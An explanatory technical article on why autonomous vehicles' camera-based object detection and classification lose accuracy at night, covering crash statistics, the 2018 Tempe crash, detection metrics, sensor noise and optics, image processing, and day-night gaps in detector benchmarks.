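# Night-time object classification in autonomous vehicles: why accuracy falls and why tests miss it

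## What the perception system does and what counts as night

An automated vehicle has to find the people, vehicles and other objects around it (object detection) and work out what kind of thing each one is (object classification). Software trained on large sets of labelled images does most of both tasks, and it makes more errors in the dark. A car that reliably recognises a pedestrian in dark clothes at noon, with ample room to stop, may find her late, give her the wrong label or miss her altogether when she crosses the same road at night without street lighting. The car may still have passed all its tests if nobody wrote down which lighting the tests assumed.

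Most US pedestrian deaths happen in the dark. *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reports that 7,080 pedestrians died in traffic crashes in 2024. Where the lighting was known, 76% of the deaths happened in the dark, 20% in daylight and 2% each at dusk and dawn. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) breaks down the same federal records by road type. The share of deaths in the dark ranged from 55% on local roads to almost 83% on interstates. "Dark" in these records includes streets with and without street lights.

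These are shares of deaths, not risk per mile walked. Jackson and colleagues note that the United States has no good national data on how far people walk. Alcohol also complicates the comparison. NHTSA estimates that in 27% of fatal pedestrian crashes the pedestrian had a blood alcohol level of 0.08 g/dL or more. Humans were driving in nearly all of these crashes, so the figures show where the harm occurs but not how well automated vehicles handle those conditions.

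### From sensor to brake

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes the usual arrangement, in which cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) send raw data to perception software. This software combines the data into a world model, in most designs a list of the road users around the car, and passes it to the software that plans the car's movements.

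A detector searches each new set of sensor data for objects and marks where they are, usually with a box. Each box gets a class label, such as pedestrian or bicycle, and a confidence score. A tracker links the boxes over time, which gives each object a history and a velocity. Path prediction then uses the object's motion and label to extend its track a few seconds ahead. The label matters because a bicycle in a traffic lane will probably stay in the lane, while a pedestrian may not. If the predicted path crosses the car's own, the planner slows the car, steers it or brakes.

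Missing an object affects this chain differently from mislabelling it. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the world model contains empty road where she is walking. The tracker and path prediction then have no object to follow, and the car drives as if nobody were there. If the system mislabels her as a cyclist, she is still in the world model and the car may brake in time, but path prediction starts from a wrong assumption about where she is likely to go.

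The best documented example of a detected object being mislabelled is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. At 9:58 p.m., a Volvo test vehicle controlled by Uber's automated driving system struck a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system labelled her a vehicle. Using lidar, it classified her as an unknown object at 5.2 seconds and a vehicle at 4.2, then switched between those two labels several times before changing to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds.

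The software erased an object's tracking history whenever its label changed. It treated an object with no history and the label "other" as stationary, and a vehicle or bicycle that had kept its label for a moment as travelling along its lane. So a woman walking across the road appeared in the world model as a succession of new objects, none of them heading into the car's path. The software did not place a bicycle in front of the car until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the design allowed. The design also delayed any braking for one second, to guard against false alarms and give the human operator time to act. The operator had been looking down. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her. Uber later changed the software so that an object keeps its history when its label changes.

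The Tempe crash shows that a car can detect a person more than 100 m away and still hit her because it keeps changing how it classifies her. The road had street lighting, and the NTSB traced the missing pedestrian label to a design that made no provision for people who cross away from a crosswalk, so the crash should not be read as a failure of vision in the dark.

### Recall, miss rate and average precision

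Suppose that a set of night images contains five pedestrians and that a detector returns five boxes with the label "pedestrian". A box is correct if it overlaps a real pedestrian closely enough. Here are the boxes in order of confidence, with invented numbers:

| Confidence | What is in the box | Share of the five pedestrians found so far | Share of boxes correct so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | pedestrian | 20% | 100% |
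| 0.90 | pedestrian | 40% | 100% |
| 0.70 | signpost | 40% | 67% |
| 0.60 | pedestrian | 60% | 75% |
| 0.40 | shadow | 60% | 60% |

If the engineers accept every box with a confidence of 0.5 or more, they keep four boxes, and three of those are correct. Recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, is three out of five, or 60%. The miss rate is the other 40%. Precision, the share of accepted boxes that are correct, is three out of four, or 75%.

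All of these figures change with the threshold. A lower threshold finds more people but raises more false alarms, which are dangerous when they make the car brake hard for something like a signpost. Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds by adding up the precision at each correct box and dividing by the number of real pedestrians. Here that gives (1 + 1 + 0.75) / 5, or 55%. The two people the detector never found add nothing to the sum. Benchmarks differ slightly in how they smooth the precision-recall curve. The mean of AP over all classes is called mAP.

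AP is useful for ranking detectors but reflects danger rather poorly. It gives a pedestrian 15 m ahead the same weight as one on the far pavement. It also doesn't clearly separate missed objects from mislabelled ones, because benchmarks score each class separately. A pedestrian labelled as a cyclist counts as a miss for pedestrians and a false alarm for cyclists. A fall in AP from day to night therefore doesn't show whether the detector is missing more objects or mislabelling more of them.

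A car processes many images a second, so its miss rate per encounter can differ from its miss rate per image. If each image had a 40% chance of a miss and the misses were independent, the car would miss an object in five successive images only about 1% of the time. But a dark coat on a dark road stays dark from one image to the next, so misses tend to cluster, and the true figure could be far higher.

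### What each sensor measures

A camera records reflected light, so it needs the sun, a street lamp or the car's own headlamps. It is the only sensor in common use on cars that captures colour and fine texture. Lidar and radar emit their own signals. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to measure distance. *A Study on Data Selection for Object Detection in Various Lighting Conditions* (2024) describes its performance as comparable by night and by day, though heavy rain and fog interfere with the beam and the units are expensive. Radar uses radio waves and measures speed as well as distance. Weather and darkness hardly affect it, but it is poor at telling one kind of object from another.

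Infrared cameras come in two forms. A near-infrared camera works much like an ordinary one but needs a lamp that emits light at 800 to 900 nanometres, which is invisible to people. Other light sources can dazzle the camera. A thermal camera needs no lamp because it records the heat that objects give off, at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. Its images have lower resolution, and objects at the same temperature as their surroundings can disappear from them.

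Darkness therefore weakens the camera, which provides the richest information about what an object is, but has little effect on lidar and radar, which measure where it is. In the Tempe crash, the woman became visible in the driving system's forward camera video only about 2 seconds before impact, when the car was some 40 m away. Radar had detected her more than 3 seconds before that. Although lidar and radar mainly measure position, Uber's system also used them to classify objects. A car that relies on cameras alone has neither sensor to supplement them.

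### Several kinds of night

Illuminance, in lux, is the amount of light that falls on a surface. Spitschan, Aguirre and colleagues (2016), in *Variation of outdoor illumination as a function of solar elevation*, give values for sunlight, moonlight and starlight. *Influence of moon and clouds on night illumination* reports measurements with the moon below the horizon, and a table from UNCG, the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, gives recommended levels for local roads with lighting. Together with round figures for twilight they make a scale:

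| Condition | Typical illuminance (lux) |
|---|---|
| Direct sun | up to 100,000 |
| Twilight | about 10, falling to about 1 |
| Local road with street lamps | about 4 on the ground, half that at face height |
| Moonlight, no lamps | about 0.2 |
| No moon, no lamps | mostly 0.0003 to 0.004 |

Noon is about 25,000 times brighter than a street-lit road at night and 100 million times brighter than starlight. "Night" therefore covers light levels that differ by a factor of more than a thousand, even without headlamps.

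Dusk and dawn are brief, and the light changes quickly. Astronomers divide twilight into stages by how far the sun is below the horizon. People can still make out objects on the ground until the sun is 6 degrees down, and only outlines until it is 12 degrees down. Full night begins at 18 degrees. Cities hardly have the last stage of twilight because of artificial light. Spitschan and colleagues found that artificial light dominated their measurements in Philadelphia once the sun was about 8 degrees down. Their darkest readings there were about 100 times brighter than their darkest readings in a rural park.

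Street lighting is uneven by design. TxDOT's *Illuminance and Luminance Design Values for Continuous Lighting*, which sets lighting levels for Texas roads, specifies an average, a minimum and a ratio between them, so a road can meet its average and still have dim stretches between the lamps. Lamps also fail, and one of the six near the Tempe crash site was out. For a camera, the light level at face height matters more than the level on the ground, because a pedestrian is an upright surface. A black coat lit at 2 lux reflects very little light.

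On an unlit road, nearly all the light comes from the headlamps, and the choice of beam determines how far it reaches. *A Study on Data Selection* puts the effective range at about 50 m for low beams and 150 m for high beams. A car at 45 mph covers 20 m a second and needs about 39 m to stop, assuming the software takes half a second to respond and the car brakes at 7 m/s², the limit in Uber's system. At 70 mph it needs about 86 m, well beyond the range of low beams. Headlamp light also weakens roughly with the square of distance, so a person at 100 m receives about a quarter of the light she would at 50 m. The same study cites a much shorter distance for pedestrians in black, who may stay invisible until the car is 10 m away, which at 45 mph is half a second before impact.

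Oncoming headlamps also make classification harder, even though they add light. The camera has to record the glaring lamps and the dark figure beside them in one image, and settings that suit the lamps can leave the figure too dark to make out.

Records and datasets seldom separate these conditions. The Berkeley Deep-Drive collection of dashcam images, which the 2024 study used, labels time of day as daytime, night-time or dusk/dawn. A night-time score on such data combines results from bright shopping streets and unlit country roads, in whatever proportion the cameras recorded them.

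### Stated limits, and who is driving

Three terms describe how lighting enters, or fails to enter, the specification and the tests.

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions a driving system is designed for. Czarnecki's *Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* lists time of day as an ODD attribute, along with road type, geographic area, traffic and weather.

An environmental assumption is a claim about the world that must be true for a system to be safe, even if the system meets its specification. One example is that enough light falls on a pedestrian for the camera to record her. A specification can depend on this assumption without stating it.

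Test coverage is the share of conditions on a defined list that the tests include. Testing ten crossing scenarios in daylight covers 100% of a list of those ten scenarios, but only 50% of a list that has each scenario once by day and once by night.

Uber restricted its Tempe tests by speed, road type, weather and road surface, but not by lighting. Czarnecki gives a sample requirement that is much stricter on paper. The system must detect pedestrians on the roadway within 10 m, with at most a one-in-a-billion probability of a miss, "within ODD conditions". Whether that limit applies at night depends on which lighting conditions the ODD includes.

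Much of the public evidence on performance in the dark concerns driver assistance, where a person drives and the car warns or brakes in an emergency. The most important function here is pedestrian automatic emergency braking (PAEB), which night-time track tests usually measure. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task within its ODD, and at the higher levels of automation no human is on standby to take over. Both kinds of system use trained classifiers, so a weakness of PAEB in the dark is relevant to automated cars. The PAEB figures do not apply directly to automated cars, which often have more sensors and always handle more of the driving.

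The Tempe car had both Volvo's emergency braking and Uber's driving system. Volvo's system could brake for pedestrians at speeds up to 43 mph, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. After the crash, Volvo simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's path and walking speed. According to the NTSB, the simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensor operation, so the results hold only if the camera works as well at night as it does in daylight.

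## How darkness degrades the camera image

On an unlit road, the light that shows a pedestrian leaves a headlamp, reflects off her clothes, passes through the windscreen and lens, and frees electrons in the sensor. An image processor then turns the electron counts into the picture that the detector receives. Each step can make her harder to see.

### Headlamps and clothing

A lamp's intensity, measured in candela, is how strongly it shines in a given direction. The illuminance in lux on a surface facing the lamp is this intensity divided by the square of the distance in metres. A beam of 10,000 candela therefore gives 10,000 / 50² = 4 lux on a pedestrian 50 m away, and 1 lux at 100 m. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Enhanced Night Visibility Series* (2005) reports measurements on a test road in Virginia that followed this rule between 61 m and 244 m.

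A low beam has a cutoff, above which it sends out little light, so that it doesn't dazzle oncoming drivers. With every headlamp that FHWA tested except the high beam, a pedestrian's legs received more light than her chest. Small errors of aim make a large difference to the cutoff's height. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which rates headlights, gives an example in *Rationale and Supporting Work for Headlight Test and Rating Protocol* (2015). If a lamp 69 cm above the road points down by a quarter of a degree, its cutoff is only 25 cm above the road at 100 m. By the same geometry, the cutoff is about 47 cm above the road at 50 m, so the main beam lights a pedestrian's lower legs and leaves the rest of her much dimmer.

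IIHS rates headlights by the distance at which they still deliver 5 lux, measured 25 cm above the road. For low beams, this distance ranges from 38 m to 140 m, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. Headlights have improved since the ratings began in 2016. IIHS gives 46% of the systems on 2026 models its top rating, though it still rates about 17% marginal or poor. But the 5 lux threshold comes from research on human drivers, and a camera may need more light.

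FHWA found that black clothes reflected 3% of the light falling on them, dry white clothes 50% and wet white clothes 22%. The brightness of a matt surface, in candela per square metre (cd/m²), is the illuminance in lux times this reflectance, divided by π. At 4 lux, black clothes have a brightness of about 0.04 cd/m² and dry white clothes about 0.64 cd/m².

The camera also needs a difference in brightness between the pedestrian and her background, and with dark clothes this difference can disappear. From far away, a person in black looks darker than the road behind her. As the car approaches, its headlamps brighten her faster than the background. At 61 m she was brighter than the background under some of FHWA's headlamps, so at some greater distance she must have matched it. The exact distance is uncertain because FHWA estimated the longer-range values for black clothes from measurements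 of white ones.

### Electrons and noise

Light arrives as photons at random times, and each photon a pixel absorbs frees about one electron. A pixel that collects 100 electrons on average may collect 90 in one image and 110 in the next, because the typical variation is the square root of the average. Cooling the sensor or improving its electronics reduces other kinds of noise, but *Notes on Images and Communication* (2026) describes this photon noise as a fundamental limit for ordinary imaging.

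The signal-to-noise ratio of a pixel is

SNR = S / √(S + D + R²)

where S is the number of electrons that light frees during one exposure, D is the number that heat frees in the same time (the dark current), and R is the read noise, the random error that the electronics add when they measure the charge. S appears under the root as well because it brings its own photon noise. With no dark current and a read noise of 3 electrons, the formula gives:

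| Signal (electrons) | Noise (electrons) | SNR | A 20% difference in brightness (electrons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 100 | 10.4 | 9.6 | 20 |
| 10 | 4.4 | 2.3 | 2 |

Better electronics would help only a little in the bottom row. *Impact of Power Supply Noise on Image Sensor Performance in Automotive Applications* (2020) shows that even with no read noise, the SNR cannot exceed the square root of the signal. For 10 electrons, that limit is 3.2.

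The last column shows why this matters for finding people. If a coat is 20% darker than the wall behind it, the difference in good light is 20 times the noise of a single pixel. At a signal of 10 electrons, the difference is only 2 electrons and the noise is 4.4, so nobody could reliably tell from one pixel whether it shows coat or wall.

A detector can still succeed because it uses many pixels. Averaging N pixels with independent noise divides the noise by √N, so averaging 100 pixels reduces it from 4.4 electrons to 0.44, and a difference of 2 electrons stands out clearly. An object usually covers enough pixels for this. At 50 m, a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide covers about 68 by 20 pixels if the focal length is 2,000 pixels (a 6 mm lens with 3-micrometre pixels).

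Combining neighboring pixels reduces noise but loses detail. In blocks of 10 by 10 pixels, a person about 70 pixels tall and 20 wide is only seven blocks tall and two wide. That may be enough to detect something upright, but it is hardly enough to tell a pedestrian from a tree trunk. Trained networks combine pixels more flexibly but face the same trade-off, so darkness may damage classification before it damages detection.

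*Dynamic Low-light Imaging with Quanta Image Sensors* (2020) points out that a larger sensor or a longer exposure collects more photons from the same scene, so lux alone doesn't determine how many electrons a pixel collects. *ISETHDR* (Liu, Shah and Wandell, 2024), a simulation of car cameras, puts large parts of a typical night driving scene at 1 to 10 cd/m². At that luminance, a pixel 1 to 3 micrometres wide collects a few dozen photons in 16 milliseconds through an f/4 lens. The pedestrian's black clothes at 50 m are at least 25 times darker, so they would yield about one photon per pixel or less. An f/2 lens lets in four times as much light, but the pedestrian would still be around or below the bottom row of the table.

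Real cameras may also perform worse than the formula predicts. *Characterisation of CMOS Image Sensor Performance in Low Light Automotive Applications* (2020) notes that in cars the strongest noise often comes from the circuits around the sensor, so improvements to the sensor can be hard to see in practice. Interference that shifts a whole row of pixels doesn't average out as independent noise does. Dark current isn't always negligible either. IEEE's *P2020 white paper* (2018), which the engineering standards body published while preparing a standard for car cameras, lists it as one of the main sources of noise at high temperatures.

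### Exposure and gain

The obvious way to collect more electrons is to expose each image for longer. Eight times the exposure turns 10 electrons into 80 and raises the SNR from 2.3 to 8.5. But anything that moves during the exposure leaves a smear, whose length is

blur in pixels = focal length in pixels × sideways speed × exposure time / distance

A pedestrian crossing at 1.5 m/s, 30 m ahead of the same camera, moves across the image at 2,000 × 1.5 / 30 = 100 pixels a second. A 5-millisecond exposure smears her image by half a pixel, and a 40-millisecond exposure smears it by 4 pixels. Her legs are only about 10 pixels wide at that distance, and a swinging leg smears more because it moves faster than the rest of her. A cyclist crossing at 6 m/s at the same distance would smear by 16 pixels in the 40-millisecond exposure.

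When the car turns, the whole image moves, no matter how far away the objects are. At 10 degrees a second, a 40-millisecond exposure smears the image by about 14 pixels. An exposure that long also limits the camera to 25 images a second.

Many LED lamps switch on and off too fast for people to notice, which complicates the choice of exposure time. IEEE gives the example of a lamp that pulses 75 times a second and is on for a tenth of each cycle. A 5-millisecond exposure can fall entirely within the 12 milliseconds of darkness between pulses. On a sensor that reads the image row by row, some rows are exposed during a pulse and others are not, which leaves dark bands across the picture. An exposure longer than a full cycle avoids this.

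*PaniCar* (2025), a study of how the slower, visible flashing of emergency lights affects driver-assistance cameras, found that a detector's confidence that an object was a car varied more widely at longer exposures.

The alternative to a longer exposure is to raise the gain, which amplifies the signal before the camera converts it to numbers. This brightens the picture but also amplifies the photon noise. With eight times the gain, 10 electrons produce as bright a pixel as 80 did before, but the signal-to-noise ratio is still at most 3.2, compared with 8.5 for eight times the exposure. The brighter picture contains no more information about a pedestrian's outline than the photons carried.

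Raising the gain reduces the effect of read noise. *Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning* (2025) explains that in most sensors nearly all of the read noise enters after the amplifier, so amplifying the signal first makes the noise smaller relative to it. In the formula, this lowers R but doesn't change the photon noise. Brightening the finished image in software reduces neither. High gain also makes lamps and other bright areas reach the sensor's upper limit sooner.

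### Bright lamps beside dark clothes

A pixel can hold only so many electrons. Once it is full, or saturated, it records the same value for everything brighter. Dynamic range is the ratio between this upper limit and the read noise, so a pixel that holds 10,000 electrons and has a read noise of 3 electrons covers a range of about 3,300 to 1. Engineers usually express this ratio in decibels, where each factor of ten adds 20 dB, so this pixel's range is about 70 dB. Liu and colleagues found that headlamps and street lamps can be 100,000 times (100 dB) brighter than dark areas near them, so a single exposure cannot record both.

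Wet roads and retroreflective clothing can also create bright areas in the image. A wet road acts partly as a mirror, reflecting oncoming headlamps towards the camera in long streaks and sending much of the car's own light forwards, away from the camera. Retroreflective strips return headlamp light almost straight to the car, so a strip can saturate in the image while the dark jacket around it stays nearly black. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) suggests that such clothing may hide pedestrians from some braking systems.

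Saturation harms detection. In *High Dynamic Range Modulo Imaging for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Contreras, Monroy and Bacca (2025) ran a standard detector on driving images and found it much less accurate on saturated images than on high-dynamic-range ones.

Cameras often extend their dynamic range by merging a long exposure, which records the dark areas, with a short one, which records the lamps. If a pedestrian moves between the two exposures, the merged image can show her twice, an artefact called ghosting.

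Merging can also produce noise at intermediate brightness. Suppose the long exposure saturates at 10,000 electrons and the short one lasts a hundredth as long. A patch just below saturation has an SNR of 100. For a slightly brighter patch, the camera has to use the short exposure, which collected only 100 electrons, and the SNR drops to 9.6. A white shirt close to the headlamps could be just bright enough to need the short exposure, and so look noisier than something darker beside it. IEEE describes one sensor whose dynamic range had to be cut from 144 dB to 120 dB to make these drops smaller.

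Some of the light from a bright lamp ends up in the wrong part of the image, as flare. Dust, scratches and the edges of the lens opening scatter it, and the glass surfaces reflect it back and forth. A modern lens coating reflects less than 1% of the light, and light must reflect at least twice to reach the sensor by this route, so Liu and colleagues put each such reflection at less than a ten-thousandth of the lamp's intensity. If the lamp is 100,000 times as bright as a pedestrian's coat, its reflection could still be up to ten times as bright as the coat.

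Flare can also spread an even haze, called veiling glare, over part of the image. If it adds 100 electrons to every pixel of both the coat and the wall, the difference between them is still 2 electrons, but the noise rises from 4.4 to 10.9 electrons. The detector would then need about six times as many pixels to pick out the coat equally well. Software can subtract the haze but not the noise it adds. A dirty windscreen makes this worse. IEEE shows two pictures taken a few milliseconds apart as a car enters a tunnel. In the first, sunlight on the dirty glass almost hides the car ahead. In the second, the glass is in shade and the car is clearly visible. Oncoming headlamps can have the same effect at night.

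A longer exposure brightens the whole image, including the flare. Liu and colleagues photographed a cyclist in front of headlamps at exposures from 5 to 40 milliseconds and simulated a similar scene with a motorcyclist. Both riders became easier to see as the exposure increased, but at 40 milliseconds the flare from the headlamps behind them covered much of their outlines.

Liu and colleagues also simulated a sensor with two light detectors in each pixel, one of them 100 times less sensitive than the other. This made the motorcyclist visible again, because the less sensitive detector did not saturate in the flare. Across all 2,000 simulated scenes, however, the detection score for cars stayed at 0.39, and the score for people rose only from 0.224 to 0.244, which they did not consider significant. They warn that an average over a whole dataset can hide a benefit in the few scenes where it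 matters, and it could hide a failure in the same way.

### The image processor

An image processor turns the sensor's output into a normal picture. Each pixel sits behind a red, green or blue filter, so the processor first fills in the two missing colours. It then corrects the colour balance, adjusts the range of brightness, reduces noise and usually compresses the result.

Noise reduction typically averages neighbouring pixels with similar values, on the assumption that small differences are noise. When the edge of a coat differs from its background by 2 electrons and the noise is 4.4 electrons, the filter has little basis for telling the edge from noise. It may smooth the edge away, producing a cleaner picture without the pedestrian's outline. IEEE warns that noise reduction can lower image resolution.

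Tone mapping fits a wide range of brightness into a normal image file. A sensor with a high dynamic range may produce 24-bit values, which have 16.8 million levels, while most detectors take 8-bit images, which have 256. Tone mapping uses a curve that gives dark areas more of the 256 levels than equal steps would. With equal steps, each level would cover 65,536 of the sensor's levels, and nearly everything in the dark would end up in the lowest one.

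Adjusting the dynamic range matters a great deal to a detector. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Toward RAW Object Detection*, trained and tested a small detector on daytime driving scenes from a 24-bit sensor. It reached an AP of 53.3% with the full image processor and 35.2% without the dynamic range adjustment. On night scenes, AP was 50.3% with processed images and 1.7% with the sensor's raw values. Both night figures came from the same scenes, so the drop was due to how the values were spread over the range, not to a lack of light. The comparison is weak evidence about detectors designed for raw sensor data.

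Tone mapping is therefore necessary, but it loses information by merging some brightness levels, which the car's main computer cannot separate again. Many processors apply a different curve to each part of the picture to brighten the dark areas. According to IEEE, this also brightens faint reflections of headlights inside the lens, so one car can appear to have two or three pairs of headlights. This problem gets worse as the camera's dynamic range increases.

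Compression can remove faint edges too, because formats such as JPEG save space by dropping fine, weak variations in brightness. It is less clear how much these losses matter in practice. When Xu and colleagues added noise reduction and JPEG compression to the other steps, AP rose slightly, from 52.1% to 53.3%. But they ran this test on daytime scenes, where most edges are far stronger than the noise, so the result may not hold for a dark coat at night.

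Colours also become less reliable. Each colour filter blocks about two thirds of the light, so a pixel collects even fewer electrons than it would without a filter. Street lamps differ in colour, and older sodium lamps give off almost nothing but yellow light, under which a red coat and a green hedge can look much the same. A simple colour correction that assumes the scene is grey on average will also go wrong on a street full of orange light. If two surfaces differ in colour but not in brightness, such errors can erase the edge between them. IEEE doesn't expect car cameras to reproduce colours exactly and asks only that colours important in traffic, such as red, amber and green, remain distinguishable.

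A person checking the finished picture may not notice any of this. AutoSens, which runs conferences on vehicle sensors, warns that noise, flare, tone mapping and merged exposures can remove details from an image that still looks well exposed. In March 2025, after its white paper, IEEE (2025) published a standard that gives engineers a common way to measure such losses. It covers flare, noise, dynamic range and flicker, among other things.

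Better images do not always improve detection by much, though. Liu and colleagues also simulated a sensor that let in more light by replacing one of every two green pixels with a clear one. Its images were visibly less noisy in dim scenes, but the AP for cars on simulated night roads rose only from 32% to 35%.

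## Why a trained classifier makes more errors on night images

An object detector is a neural network controlled by millions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software shows it labelled images and adjusts the weights until its boxes and labels match the correct ones as closely as possible. The detector learns which patterns of pixels tend to go with the label "pedestrian", without being given a definition of one. Night images contain weaker versions of those patterns, along with other patterns that rarely occur by day.

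### Edges, colours and pairs of lights

The first layers of most image networks compare neighbouring pixels. A simple edge filter subtracts one pixel's value from the next. If a coat has a value of 120 and the wall behind it 150, the filter's response is 30. If, in a night image, the values are 12 and 15, the response is only 3. Later layers combine these responses into textures and shapes, such as a leg or a wheel, and the last layers turn the shapes into a label and a confidence score. Many networks rescale the responses between layers, but usually by averages fixed during training, so weak responses stay weak. Brightening the image first helps, but it also amplifies the noise.

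Networks also use colour to find outlines, but colour is less reliable under street lamps. Parts of an object may not be visible at all. If the headlamps light a pedestrian's legs and her dark jacket blends into the road behind her, the network must classify her from her legs alone, and its training images may have included few people without a visible torso. *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), which presents street images from 31 European cities, lists low contrast, loss of colour and motion blur as problems of its night recordings.

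Vehicles can change even more in appearance. An oncoming car at night may be two bright spots with nothing visible between them. *ProvRain* (Varathakumaran and Paramanandham, 2025) describes a detector designed for this. The detector first detects anything that resembles a lamp, then classifies each candidate as a headlight, a tail light or an artefact such as a reflection. It pairs two lights if they are at about the same height in the image and a plausible distance apart. A tracker follows them from image to image, and lights that grow or move apart indicate an approaching vehicle.

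A general-purpose detector has to learn something like these rules from examples, and the rules can fail. Two motorcycles side by side can look like one car, and a wet road can reflect a second pair of lights below the first. On rainy night images, Varathakumaran and Paramanandham found that a standard detector sometimes mistook reflections and rain for car lights. The detector found 78% of the lights, and its classifications were right 82% of the time.

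### Learning mostly from daylight

A detector trained on daytime images faces a distribution shift at night. Hashemi, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) give an idea of its size in *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation*. They ran 1,000 day and 100 night images from BDD100K, the Berkeley dashcam dataset, through a network trained on ordinary photographs, then sorted the images into six groups by the network's internal responses. 81% of the images their software labelled as night landed in the same group. Rain was the next most concentrated property, at 50%. The measure favours rare properties, and night was rare here by design, but the result suggests that darkness changes a network's responses more consistently than most other conditions.

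Adding some night images to the training data helps, but their share matters because training minimises an average:

average loss = (1 − q) × loss on day images + q × loss on night images

If 5% of the training images are night images, an adjustment that lowers the loss (a measure of error) on day images by 0.01 still lowers the average loss even if it raises the loss on night images by 0.18. If 40% are night images, the same adjustment lowers the average only if the night loss rises by less than 0.015. Many adjustments help with both kinds of image, so the conflict between them is often milder than in these examples.

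The BDD100K dataset is fairly balanced between day and night. *BDD100K* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes roughly equal numbers of day and night videos. *Multi-Modal Guided Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2026) counts 36,728 daytime, 27,961 night and 5,027 dawn or dusk training images, so 40% are night images. In PVDN, the night-driving dataset that ProvRain uses, 56% of the images are night scenes.

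A dataset can have a balanced share of night images but few that show pedestrians or certain kinds of road. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (2026) divides BDD100K by road type and time of day, and requires at least 200 images and 500 people to test pedestrian detection in a given condition. City streets met this requirement by day and by night, residential streets met it only by day, and highways never met it. A detector trained on BDD100K therefore probably learns what pedestrians look like at night mostly from city streets, which usually have lamps. *WorkIng* (2026), which presents a dataset of highway roadworks, leaves pedestrians, buses and motorcycles out of its night test because it has too few labelled examples of them.

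Researchers also create the imbalance on purpose, training a detector only on daytime images to test how well it works in unfamiliar conditions. The largest published day-night gaps come from such experiments, but a carmaker that has any night images would have no reason to train this way.

### How large the gap is

Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K. They tested the detectors on other clear daytime images from the same dataset, and on images of fog, rain, snow and night from a different one, ACDC. They scored the detectors with mAP50, a version of mAP in which a box counts as a match if its overlap with the real object is at least half of the total area the two cover.

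Detection accuracy fell far more at night than in rain, snow or fog. Compared with clear daylight, mAP50 fell by 50% to 63% at night, 19% to 35% in rain, 16% to 24% in snow and at most 3% in fog. The mAP50 of YOLO11m, the most accurate detector, fell from 68.2% in daylight to 31.7% at night.

These night figures probably exaggerate the loss. The night test contains 2,000 cars and 829 people but only 57 buses and 22 trucks, and mAP gives every class the same weight. The average for cars and people alone still falls by 27% to 39%, depending on the detector.

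The rarity of trucks in the night test also distorts their score, because precision would fall sharply even if the detector worked as well in the dark. If a detector mistakes one car in 100 for a truck, the daylight test, which has 39,711 cars, would have about 400 false trucks and 2,205 real ones. The night test would have 20 false trucks and 22 real ones.

The change of dataset is a smaller concern. The fog images also come from ACDC, yet YOLO11m's score for cars was almost the same on them (82.6%) as on clear images from BDD100K (83.1%). If the new cameras and streets had caused most of the loss at night, they should have lowered the score in fog too.

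Karbouj, Altenbuchner and Krüger (2026) reach a much milder conclusion in *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles*, that poor lighting "slightly affected the results", but they base it on a single night picture. They compared YOLOv5, which finds and labels objects in one step, with Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them. They trained both models on a mix of real and synthetic images that included night scenes.

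Karbouj and colleagues also recommend Faster R-CNN for low light, citing an AP of 32.8% against 30.6% for YOLOv5. Those scores come from a general validation set, and the Faster R-CNN was trained on 5,000 images, while the YOLOv5 was trained on 2,000 at a lower resolution. When trained on the same images as Faster R-CNN, YOLOv5 scored 37.1%. The study therefore provides little evidence about the size of the day-night gap or which design performs better in the dark.

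Larger experiments within BDD100K give a better idea. Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts*, trained several YOLO detectors on about 25,000 daytime images each, and others on day and night images together. They tested each detector on 3,929 day and 3,929 night images. The table compares one of their detectors with those from other studies:

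| Study | Detector | Training images | Day score | Night score | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahin and colleagues | YOLO11m | clear day | 68.2% | 31.7% | 54% |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | clear day | 52.6% | 35.4% | 33% |
| Hashemi and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | clear day and night | 51.7% | 41.1% | 21% |
| Pavlitska and colleagues | YOLOv7x | day | 60.5% | 50.4% | 17% |
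| Pavlitska and colleagues | YOLOv7x | day and night | 60.8% | 57.1% | 6% |
| Yu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | day | 30.6% | 23.6% | 23% |
| Yu and colleagues | Faster R-CNN | all times of day | 29.5% | 26.0% | 12% |

The scores are mAP50, except that Yu and colleagues used a stricter AP, which demands closer overlap, and counted dawn and dusk with night.

How much accuracy a detector loses at night depends largely on whether its training images include night scenes. Across all the setups that Pavlitska and colleagues tried, detectors trained only on daytime images lost 7 to 12 percentage points at night, while those trained on both day and night images lost less than 4. The number and variety of daytime images may matter too. Hashemi and colleagues trained their day-only detector on 5,000 clear-weather images, a fifth as many as Pavlitska and colleagues used, and it lost 17 points. The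 two studies also used different detectors, so their results are only roughly comparable.

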